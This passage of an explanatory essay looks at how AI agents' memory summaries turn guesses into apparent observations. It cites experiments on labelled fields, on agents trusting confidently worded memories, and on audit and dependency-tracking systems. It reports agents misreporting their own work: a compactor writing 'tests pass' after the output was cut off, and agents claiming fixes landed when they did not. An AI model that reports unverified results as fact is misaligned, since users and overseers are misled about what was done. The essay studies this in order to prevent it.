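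A separate group of Turkish speakers described the same photographs. They used the indirect suffix only 48% of the time when the aftermath left little doubt about what had happened, as when a woman stands next to a soap bubble, compared with 81% for less obvious events. Memory errors were also slightly more common for the obvious events, so speakers were less likely to mark an inference in the cases where people more often mistook it for an observation. A compactor that infers a passing test result may also leave the inference unmarked, because it can't label an inference it doesn't notice making.

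Research with children is mixed. Turkish four-year-olds correctly identified the source of newly learned facts 40% of the time, compared with 24% for English-speaking children in an earlier study, but Tosun and Vaid note that the difference disappeared by the age of six. Ünal and colleagues point out that no one had tested the two groups in the same study. A study that directly compared Korean and English speakers found no difference, although Korean, like Turkish, marks sources in its grammar.

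There is little evidence that having to mark sources improves people's memory of them. An agent needs this memory less because it can read the mark in its summary, as long as the next compaction keeps the mark.

### Brackets and labels under compression

Kwon (2026) argues in *Explicit, Not Longer* that compression tends to remove an optional "reportedly", and that a required field should survive better, much as a compulsory suffix does. To test this, Kwon wrote 60 claims in two ways. One claim was that a patient is allergic to penicillin. The patient's adult son had reported this, and nobody had confirmed it against the records. In one version, the source and certainty followed the claim on separate labelled lines, and in the other, the same words followed it in brackets.

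A model then compressed batches of eight notes to at most 25 words or at most 12. Another model call, which did not see the original note, judged whether the result presented the claim as established or as qualified, or left it out. When Claude Haiku 4.5 compressed the notes, the claim's status survived in 30.3% of cases with labels and 14.4% with brackets. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%.

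The advantage of labels over brackets was spread across many claims. Labels did better on 37 claims and brackets on two with Haiku, and labels did better on 30 and brackets on eight with Sonnet. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, registered a prediction and repeated the test on Haiku, where labels were ahead by 15.6 percentage points. The effect was small with looser word limits, so the format seems to matter mainly when a compactor has to discard a lot.

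Many claims lost their status because they disappeared. At the 25-word limit, Haiku dropped 45% of the labelled claims and 52% of the bracketed ones. Among the claims it kept, about 80% of the labelled ones were still qualified, compared with 43% of the bracketed ones.

The labelled version differed from the bracketed one in several ways at once, so Kwon tested four more forms. The rates for these follow from the differences that Kwon reports:

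| How the note gives the source and certainty | Status kept, Haiku | Status kept, Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled lines | 30% | 56% |
| Full sentences ("This came from… It is…") | 34% | 54% |
| Short phrase without brackets | 21% | 54% |
| Separate lines without labels | 21% | 43% |
| Brackets, plus an irrelevant sentence | 15% | 31% |
| Brackets | 14% | 41% |

Adding labels to otherwise identical lines helped on both models, by 9.7 and 12.8 points, but lengthening the note with an irrelevant sentence didn't help on either. The irrelevant sentence seems to have hurt results on Sonnet, though an automatic check that uses no model found the opposite, so Kwon claims only that length doesn't help. Full sentences worked about as well as labels. The remaining advantage of labels is that a program can check them, for example by rejecting a note marked "asserted" when the source text contains a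 hedge.

Kwon doesn't report how many of the 60 claims were inferences rather than hearsay. The paper groups them by subject: 17 concern work projects, eight are medical, and seven each are news items, personal memories, schedules, estimates and claims with conflicting sources. The estimates, such as a department having around eighty people, come closest to inferences, but an estimate can also be hearsay. The certainty field has options for asserted, hedged, rumoured and unverified claims, but not for inferred ones. The experiment doesn't establish that labels protect inferences as well as they protect hearsay, though they may well do so.

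It also gave every note the right status from the start. In the login example, the compactor treated a missing test result as a pass, and it would probably have labelled that result "asserted". Kwon acknowledges that a wrong label is worse than a missing one. In a pilot, a model filled in every field itself in all ten notes and marked eight claims as something other than plainly asserted. This is encouraging, but ten notes are too few to show how often a model would mislabel its own inferences.

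### Whether agents act on the status

A status that survives compaction is useful only if it changes what the agent does. Two months earlier, Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, had given five models the job of granting or refusing access to files. Alice was entitled only to view them, but the agent's memory described her as an administrator in one of seven ways:

| Wording in memory | Wrongly granted requests, range over five models |
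|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% |
| The same, as something "a user states" | 47–81% |
| The same, falsely credited to the "system of record" | 81% |
| Alice is "probably" an admin | 0–40% |
| "Rumor has it" that she is | 0–40% |
| "A user thinks" that she is | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0–1% |

The repeated 81% reflects the mix of requests, not five models independently arriving at the same error rate. The effect of confident versus doubtful wording is more informative. "A user states" and "a user thinks" name the same source, but agents generally obeyed the first and never the second. Kwon concludes that agents respond to how confident a claim sounds, not to its source. This is slightly too strong, since "a user states" reduced wrong grants to 47% on Haiku. But it had little or no effect on the other four models, and most models treated "reportedly" like a plain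 assertion.

A separate warning tag was unreliable. Kwon tested memories that stated the wrong clearance as fact, with a tag saying that nobody had verified it. Two models ignored the tag completely and a third nearly did, but wrong grants fell from 77% to 33% on Haiku and to 18% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. An explicit instruction not to trust the memory prevented every wrong grant, but agents then referred every request to someone else, even when the memory was correct. When they could also consult a reliable staff directory, the three models Kwon tested made the right decision every time.

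These results complicate the case for labelled fields, because a label may survive compression and still not influence an agent that reads a confident claim next to it. Kwon's later experiment did not test what agents did with the labels. Expressing the doubt in the claim itself is probably safer. The models in both papers are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, and labels may have more influence on newer ones.

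The directory gave agents a way to find out, which no wording can provide. Three recent designs try to preserve that ability by linking memories to their evidence.

### Summaries linked to raw records

TierMem, which Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Lossy to Verified*, keeps the complete history in unchangeable pages of about 1,000 tokens. Each summary entry links to the pages it came from. When a question arrives, the software retrieves relevant entries, and a small model called the router decides whether they are enough to answer it. If not, the agent reads the linked pages and can search the rest of the history for up to three rounds. It can then save what it finds as a new linked entry.

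TierMem correctly answered 85.1% of questions on a benchmark about long conversations, compared with 75.5% using only summaries and 87.3% always reading the raw history. TierMem used 54.1% fewer input tokens than always reading the raw history and took 6.8 seconds per question instead of 17.2. Including the router's own input, which the token figure omits, reduces the saving to about 46%.

Without the links, agents had to search the raw history from scratch, and accuracy fell modestly, from 85.1% to 83.6%. The router's mistakes matter more, since it identified only 72% of the questions that required the raw history.

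An invented result would be especially hard for the router to catch. If someone asks about a peanut allergy and the summary mentions only "dietary preferences", the summary is clearly missing detail. But if someone asks whether the tests passed, an entry reading "tests pass" looks like a complete answer, with no obvious sign that the router should open the log. Zhu and colleagues trained the router on summaries that gave wrong answers as well as vague ones, but its only inputs are the question and the summary.

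A link can also make an unfounded entry look supported. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from a step that merely influenced it. The forty lines of test output influenced the entry "tests pass", so a link between them would be accurate, but nothing in those lines supports the entry. Someone still has to follow the link and check the entry against the output.

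### Audits of whether the history supports a memory

In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) have models make this comparison before the agent stores a memory. Their method, DerivAudit, starts with the passages that the memory cites, then adds up to 12 others from earlier in the history. It splits the memory into the claims that would all have to be true, including those about causes, timing and whether something was only planned, and requires support for each one. The method that deletes OpenClaw entries without a source is less strict, because it can accept partial support.

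In one case, the history records Sharon Brown's hope of establishing a sports academy, but the stored memory describes her as actively building it. Such changes became more common as models repeatedly rewrote memories. After the first extraction, 16% of Gemma's memories misstated whether something was planned, uncertain or real, and by the fourth round 78% did. With Qwen, the share rose from 12% to 93%. Other conditions also changed between rounds, so repetition may not be the only cause.

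Of 400 memories that models had written from long conversations, nearly half lacked adequate support in the passages they cited. The wider search found support for about 60% of these, leaving about a fifth of all the memories without adequate support. Deleting every memory with inadequate citations would therefore remove many sound ones.

Models were much worse at rejecting the unsupported memories. With the wider history and the detailed check, they accepted 59% to 89% of them, depending on the model, and rejected 3% to 9% of the supported ones. False memories are hard to catch partly because each fact in them may be true. Sharon wants an academy and her friends are supportive, but the history doesn't show them supporting her in building one.

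More thorough checking can make models reject valid memories. Liu and Zhao asked models to confirm four additional details, all known to be true, of valid memories. Gemma's acceptance rate for these memories fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's hardly changed. An audit requires extra retrieval and model calls for each memory, and a more thorough one can leave the agent without information it needs.

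### Results stored with what they depend on

A correct observation can also go out of date without anyone contradicting it. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a software library that passes a security check. The library uses a model signed with a key. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key is no longer valid. When the user then asks to publish the library, the agent finds the record of the passed check and has no reason to think of the key.

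Their system, Tether, stores each result with the exact versions of whatever it depends on:

1. When a check returns a pass, a model records the pass and its dependencies.
2. Before the agent reads its memory, the software follows these dependencies through all the stored records.
3. If any of them has failed or has a newer version, the software shows the result as unsettled instead of passed.
4. The agent can then run the check again.

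In simulated histories, agents with an ordinary memory of facts published 62% of the items that failed because of something they depended on, while agents with Tether published 0.3%. Tether needed 2.5 checks per request, compared with 4.1 for checking everything and 1.1 for the ordinary memory. Marking every stored pass as unsettled after any failure was equally safe but took 32% more checks than Tether.

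Changing the displayed status worked better than giving the agent the reasons for doubt. When Wang and colleagues showed agents the records behind each pass but left the pass in place, the agents published 2.6% of the failing items. This fits Kwon's finding that agents follow a confidently stated claim even when a warning accompanies it.

Tether fails when nobody records a dependency. When users mentioned an item's dependencies in one session and the check happened in another, agents published 9% or 22% of the failing items, depending on which came first. In those tests, agents published one of 370 failing items whose dependencies were all on record, but 40 of 81 where one was missing. Tether also withdrew about 10% of passes that were still valid, because a newer version of something had appeared.

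One of its rules forbids recording assumed outcomes. The model that writes the memory may record a pass only if the checking tool returned one, even if a pass seems to follow from other facts. The rule appears to have worked, since the 6,838 stored passes that later went out of date were all true when written. But the tool in these simulations always gave a clear answer, so the model never had to summarize a check whose output broke off before the result.

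### The login summary with its evidence

The original summary of the login repair was "login bug fixed, tests pass". Giving each claim its own source and status produces something quite different, shown here for a project that uses the Python test runner pytest:

| Claim | Source | Status | Command that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some customers with a capital letter in their email address cannot log in | User's message | Reported | `pytest -q -k capital_email` on the old code |
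| Line 12 of the login function has changed | Confirmation from the editing tool | Observed | `git diff login.py` |
| The test suite started, and its result is unknown | Test output, cut off after forty lines | Start observed, result unverified | `pytest -q \| tail -n 1` |
| The change may fix the login bug | Agent's reasoning | Inferred, untested | `pytest -q -k capital_email` on the new code |

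The first and last commands assume that the agent has written a test named `capital_email`, which tries to log in with such an address. Without that test, the whole suite could pass while the bug remained. The third command prints only the last line, where pytest reports how many tests passed and failed. Repeating the original command would have printed the same forty lines without the result.

The wording in the first column should remain accurate even if a later compactor removes the other three. "The test suite started, and its result is unknown" is still true without a label, but "tests pass (unverified)" claims more than the agent knows once "(unverified)" is deleted. Like the staff directory in Kwon's experiment, the commands make it possible to check the claim instead of deciding how far to trust it.

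No one has tested this format as a whole, and its weakest part is that the compactor still chooses the status. A program could catch some mistakes by requiring every "observed" entry to quote a line from a tool's output. This would catch the invented pass, since there was no such line, but it would miss a misread line, like the "No fixes applied" that one agent took to mean its code was clean.

The other difficulty is space. Marking has turned five words into a table, and OpenClaw's summaries have about forty entries each. If a compactor marked only the doubtful entries to save room, an unmarked entry might be either an observation or an inference the compactor failed to notice, as with an English sentence that lacks "apparently". A one-word status on every entry would avoid that ambiguity, and the compactor could reserve commands for results that the next action depends on, such as the test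 run before a release.

Once the tests pass, the entry should also include the version of the code they ran on. If the agent then edits the login function again, the software can reset the result to "unknown", so nobody has to remember that the earlier pass no longer applies.

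## When the stored inference is correct

Most pragmatic inferences are true. A champion who hits a cinder block usually breaks it, and when an agent starts tests after a sensible edit, they usually pass. In Min and Chen's sample of decisions and to-dos, 90.6% of the entries without a source were correct, nearly the same as the 92.2% of entries with one. It is therefore not obvious what is wrong with recording such an inference as an observation.

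Yang and colleagues found a good test case in a coding agent that ran `npm install`, a command that downloads the packages a JavaScript project needs. The agent then reported that the command had created package-lock.json, a file that lists the exact versions installed. According to the records, the file was absent beforehand and the installation succeeded in the same directory, but the agent never looked for the file afterwards.

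The human annotators accepted the claim because npm normally creates this file, which is a good reason to believe it. Yang and colleagues' automatic detector flagged it because nobody had confirmed by observation that the file was there. Philosophers have a related disagreement about memory.

### Whether memory can add to what a person knows

Philosophers call a belief justified if the person holding it has good enough grounds for it. According to The Brains Blog's *5 memory as an epistemically generative source* (2019), they disagree about whether memory can supply such grounds itself. Preservationists think memory can only keep grounds that came from another source, such as perception or reasoning. Generativists think it can also create new ones.

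Tyler Burge gives a strong argument that some memory must preserve the support for a thought. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains that he describes a "purely preservative" memory, which keeps a thought together with its support. Someone working through a long proof, for example, uses the result of step three in step nine. If memory kept the result without its support, they would have to prove step three again each time they needed it, and reasoning over time would be impossible. Burge also recognizes other kinds of memory, such as remembering one's own birthday party, so his argument leaves open whether memory can sometimes add support.

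Many philosophers accept that further claim as common sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* quotes one who sums it up as "garbage in, garbage out". On this view, a compactor's guess that "tests pass" is still a guess when the agent reads it an hour later.

Jennifer Lackey's *Memory as a generative epistemic source* (2005) challenges this view. Senor's *Preserving Preservationism* (2007) retells one of her examples. Nora's friends have convinced her, without good reason, that atheists are unreliable. Calvin, a very reliable atheist, tells her that Hitler was raised a Christian, and, caught off guard, she believes him. Years later, she has learned nothing new and has forgotten her view of atheists, but she still believes what Calvin told her. Lackey argues that Nora did not know this at first, because her own beliefs gave her a reason to doubt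 it, but knows it now.

Senor replies that memory added no support. Calvin's word supported the belief from the start, and Nora later just forgot a reason to doubt it. Senor also questions whether she knows it even now. Forgotten evidence can still support a belief, so perhaps a forgotten reason for doubt can still undermine one.

Senor's answer seems right for summaries. If it were wrong, a compactor could turn a guess into knowledge by deleting the note that the test output was cut off. Lackey could fairly object that Nora's doubt was a prejudice, whereas the missing output is a good reason for doubt. Lackey's example therefore does little to justify deleting a well-founded reservation.

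Lackey also considers people who see a detail without attending to it and form a belief about it only when they recall the scene. Senor accepts that memory can produce a new, justified belief in this way, but the person's grounds for the belief still seem to come from having seen the detail.

In *Generative memory*, Michaelian (2011) argues that memory can justify believing something the person never perceived. For example, people who have looked at a photograph often remember a wider view than it showed. Michaelian relies on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs. What people add to their memories is usually accurate, so by this standard they are justified in believing it. Michaelian also holds that they count as remembering the whole scene, although they saw only part of it.

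This view is the most favourable to recording "tests pass", since that guess is usually right too. *Prospects for epistemic generationism about memory* (Tooming and Miyazono, 2024) raises a difficulty for such arguments. Either the person has no justification for the added content, or they are justified because they could already have inferred it from what they knew. In the second case, the justification comes from inference and memory has only preserved it.

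Tooming and Miyazono nevertheless think that memory sometimes generates justification. In their example, Naomi shoots at goal, falls over, and loses sight of the ball until it is in the net. She later correctly remembers its whole flight. They argue that her memory filled the gap using a built-in principle that objects move along continuous paths, and that ordinary reasoning has no access to this principle in the form that memory uses.

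Part of their evidence is Papenmeier and colleagues' football experiment, which had no unwarned group and so can't show that the viewers' explicit knowledge made no difference. Even if they are right about Naomi, "tests pass" is a different sort of conclusion because it depends on general knowledge about software, which an agent can use in ordinary reasoning. Any justification for the entry comes from that reasoning, so the entry deserves only as much trust as the inference did.

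Naomi is right about the path of the ball, but if she believes that she watched it all the way, her memory contains a mistake that is easy to overlook. Michaelian points out that when people judge that a memory comes from experience, this judgment becomes part of what they remember. An agent that records an inferred pass as an observed one makes the same mistake, even if the tests did pass.

### Why an accurate account may not be a memory

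In 1966, C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher proposed a theory of how remembering differs from merely being right about the past. Michaelian and Robins, in *Beyond the causal theory?*, summarize its three main conditions. The person must have experienced the event, must represent it now, and must do so because of that experience.

In their example, Roger goes to a magic show and later loses all memory of his past in an accident. The accident also leaves him prone to inventing stories about himself, and by chance one of them matches the show in every detail. His story is accurate, but he isn't remembering, because the show had no influence on the story.

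Suppose the login tests did pass. The entry "tests pass" is then true, but the result had no influence on it, because the output broke off before the result appeared. The compactor would have written the same words if the tests had failed, so a reader can't use the entry to find out how the tests went, even though the inference was correct.

The agent's claim about package-lock.json is better connected to the facts. The successful installation created the file, if it exists, and also led the agent to report it. If the installation had visibly failed, the agent would probably not have made the claim. But if npm had succeeded without writing the file, perhaps because of an unusual setting, the agent would still have made it.

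Martin and Deutscher also require the experience to leave a lasting trace in the person that produces the later memory. By this condition, if Roger describes the show to his friend Lane before the accident and Lane describes it back to him afterwards, Roger has relearned what happened, not remembered it. For practical purposes this difference matters less, because Lane's account still depends on what happened at the show, whereas an invented test result doesn't depend on the test run's outcome.

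Philosophers disagree about how much a memory can change and still count as one. Sven Bernecker allows a memory to lose detail but not to gain any, so someone who received a bicycle can later remember only receiving a gift. By that standard, "ran the tests" is an acceptable summary of the login session, but "tests pass" is not. Michaelian allows additions as long as they don't go "too far beyond" the original, and admits that this limit is vague. It might permit remembering a slightly wider view than a photograph showed. A test result seems a much larger addition, because it answers the question the tests were meant to settle.

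### Errors as by-products of a useful system

Many psychologists think that memory errors come from processes that usually help. Michaelian reports two arguments by Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis. They argue that storing the gist of an experience helps a mind with limited capacity efficiently keep what it is most likely to need. They also argue that people use memory to imagine the future, which never repeats the past exactly, so they need to recombine pieces of different experiences. Researchers study memory errors, like visual illusions, to learn about processes that normally work well and so go unnoticed.

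According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Katherine Puddifoot and Lisa Bortolotti similarly argue that the mechanisms behind certain false memories are "epistemically innocent" because overall they make people more likely to gain true beliefs or knowledge.

This is a good defence of drawing inferences, but a weaker one of forgetting that they were inferences. Someone who remembers inferring that the block broke can make the same predictions as someone who thinks they heard it. Keeping track of the source may take effort that people can't always spare, but in a summary it may need only one extra word, as in "tests should pass" instead of "tests pass".

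Treating such memories as evidence can also be circular. In *The justificatory power of memory experience*, Teng compares some constructed memories to perceptions shaped by a person's other mental states. For instance, someone who expects a friend to be angry may see anger in a neutral face. Taking the face as further evidence of anger would be a mistake, because the expectation produced what they saw. An agent makes a similar mistake if it infers a test result from its confidence in an edit and later becomes more confident in the edit because of that result.

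### Counting the same evidence twice

The size of this mistake is easy to calculate for an imaginary case. Suppose that an edit to the login function is 90% likely to work, which means odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that the tests are 20 times likelier to pass if the fix works than if it doesn't. Someone who sees the tests pass should multiply the odds by 20:

9 × 20 = 180, or odds of 180 to 1

180 / (180 + 1) = 99.4%

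An agent that reads an invented "tests pass" will reach the same 99.4%, but nobody has observed anything new, so its evidence still supports only 90%. It believes the risk of failure is about 0.55%, which is about 18 times lower than the 10% it should believe.

The effect is clearer over 1,000 such edits. For simplicity, assume that a working fix always passes the tests and that a faulty one passes 5% of the time:

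| | Fix works | Fix is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tests would pass | 900 | 5 |
| Tests would fail | 0 | 95 |

If the agent records a pass every time without checking, it will be right in 905 cases out of 1,000. The other 95 are all faulty fixes that the tests would have caught. An agent that ran the tests and released only the fixes that passed would release five faulty ones. The agent that assumed the passes releases 100, though it expects only five or six.

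In the 905 cases where the inference is correct, the agent's confidence happens to match that of someone who saw the tests pass. But the agent can't distinguish these cases from the 95 where the inference is wrong, so its confidence isn't reasonable in any of them.

A related problem arises in philosophy, where some theories of memory count both remembering something and having believed it earlier as grounds for believing it now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that people would then gain justification simply by remembering. One reply is that a belief can have two sources of support without having more support in total. That reply does not work for an agent that multiplies its odds for an inferred pass, because the agent treats the pass as additional evidence.

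False confidence can also make a quick check look like a waste of time. Suppose that the tests take one minute and a faulty release takes an hour to repair. If releasing without testing leads to an average of six minutes of repairs, the tests are well worth running. But an agent that believes they have already passed expects an average of only about 20 seconds of repairs, so it will see no reason to run them again.

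### Inferences that are safe to record without a check

An agent can't confirm everything, and every check leaves something else to assume. An unchecked claim deserves more confidence when the records show that the conditions for the usual result were met. In the npm case, they largely did. The file was absent, and the command ran in the right directory and succeeded.

In another report examined by Yang and colleagues, a similar inference failed. An agent pushed a fix to a branch and reported that it was "already on that PR" (pull request, a set of changes submitted for review). Pushing to a branch normally updates its pull request, but this one had been closed to further changes for over an hour because its contents were already part of the main code. The push succeeded, but it did not add the fix to the pull request.

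In another session, an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done". It had pushed to the main repository, but the pull request tracked an outside contributor's copy. Both agents inferred that a successful command had had its usual effect, without checking that it had acted on the right target.

Yang and colleagues recommend checking claims more thoroughly when more depends on them. One report they studied contained a wrong count, but its comparison of two directories was still usable. Someone who believed the claim about the pull request could have thought the accepted code contained a fix that it lacked. An error also does less harm if someone is likely to notice it early. The agent would probably discover that package-lock.json was missing when it tried to save the file with its other changes, whereas customers might be the first to discover that a login bug remained.

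On these grounds, the annotators were right to accept the npm claim. The detector was also right that nobody had seen the file, and one short command would have checked for it. The agent could have met both standards by writing "`npm install` succeeded, which normally creates package-lock.json". The next agent would then know to check for the file if a later step depended on it.

The login fix is not safe to record this way. A 10% risk of failure is high for a release, the tests take only a minute, and the test result is exactly what the user wants to know.

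### Withdrawing a claim when its basis fails

Even a correct inference can lose its support. Suppose the agent learns that the login page doesn't use the function it edited. If it knows that it inferred from the edit that the tests passed, it should become unsure again whether they did. They may still have passed, but it no longer has a good reason to think so.

An agent that believes it saw the tests pass will think it has independent evidence that the fix works, so it may keep the claim and even doubt the new information. That would be reasonable if it had observed the result, so labeling an inference as an observation does harm even when the claim is true.

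People who have forgotten why they believe something face a version of this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma for the view that a belief keeps its justification after the person forgets the evidence. The person might later learn something that discredits the forgotten evidence. If the belief is still justified, its justification comes from discredited evidence. If it isn't, the person has lost their justification by learning something that seems to them unrelated to the belief.

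An agent can avoid the dilemma if its record includes the basis for each claim. Otherwise the claim may go unexamined because whoever continues the work will read the report instead of retracing the steps behind it, as Yang and colleagues point out. Dependency records like Tether's allow a result to be withdrawn automatically, but only if they list what the result actually depends on. If the record presents an inferred pass as the output of a test run, it will probably list the tests and the version of the code. The reasoning about the edit will be missing, so the pass will not be withdrawn if that reasoning turns out to be wrong.
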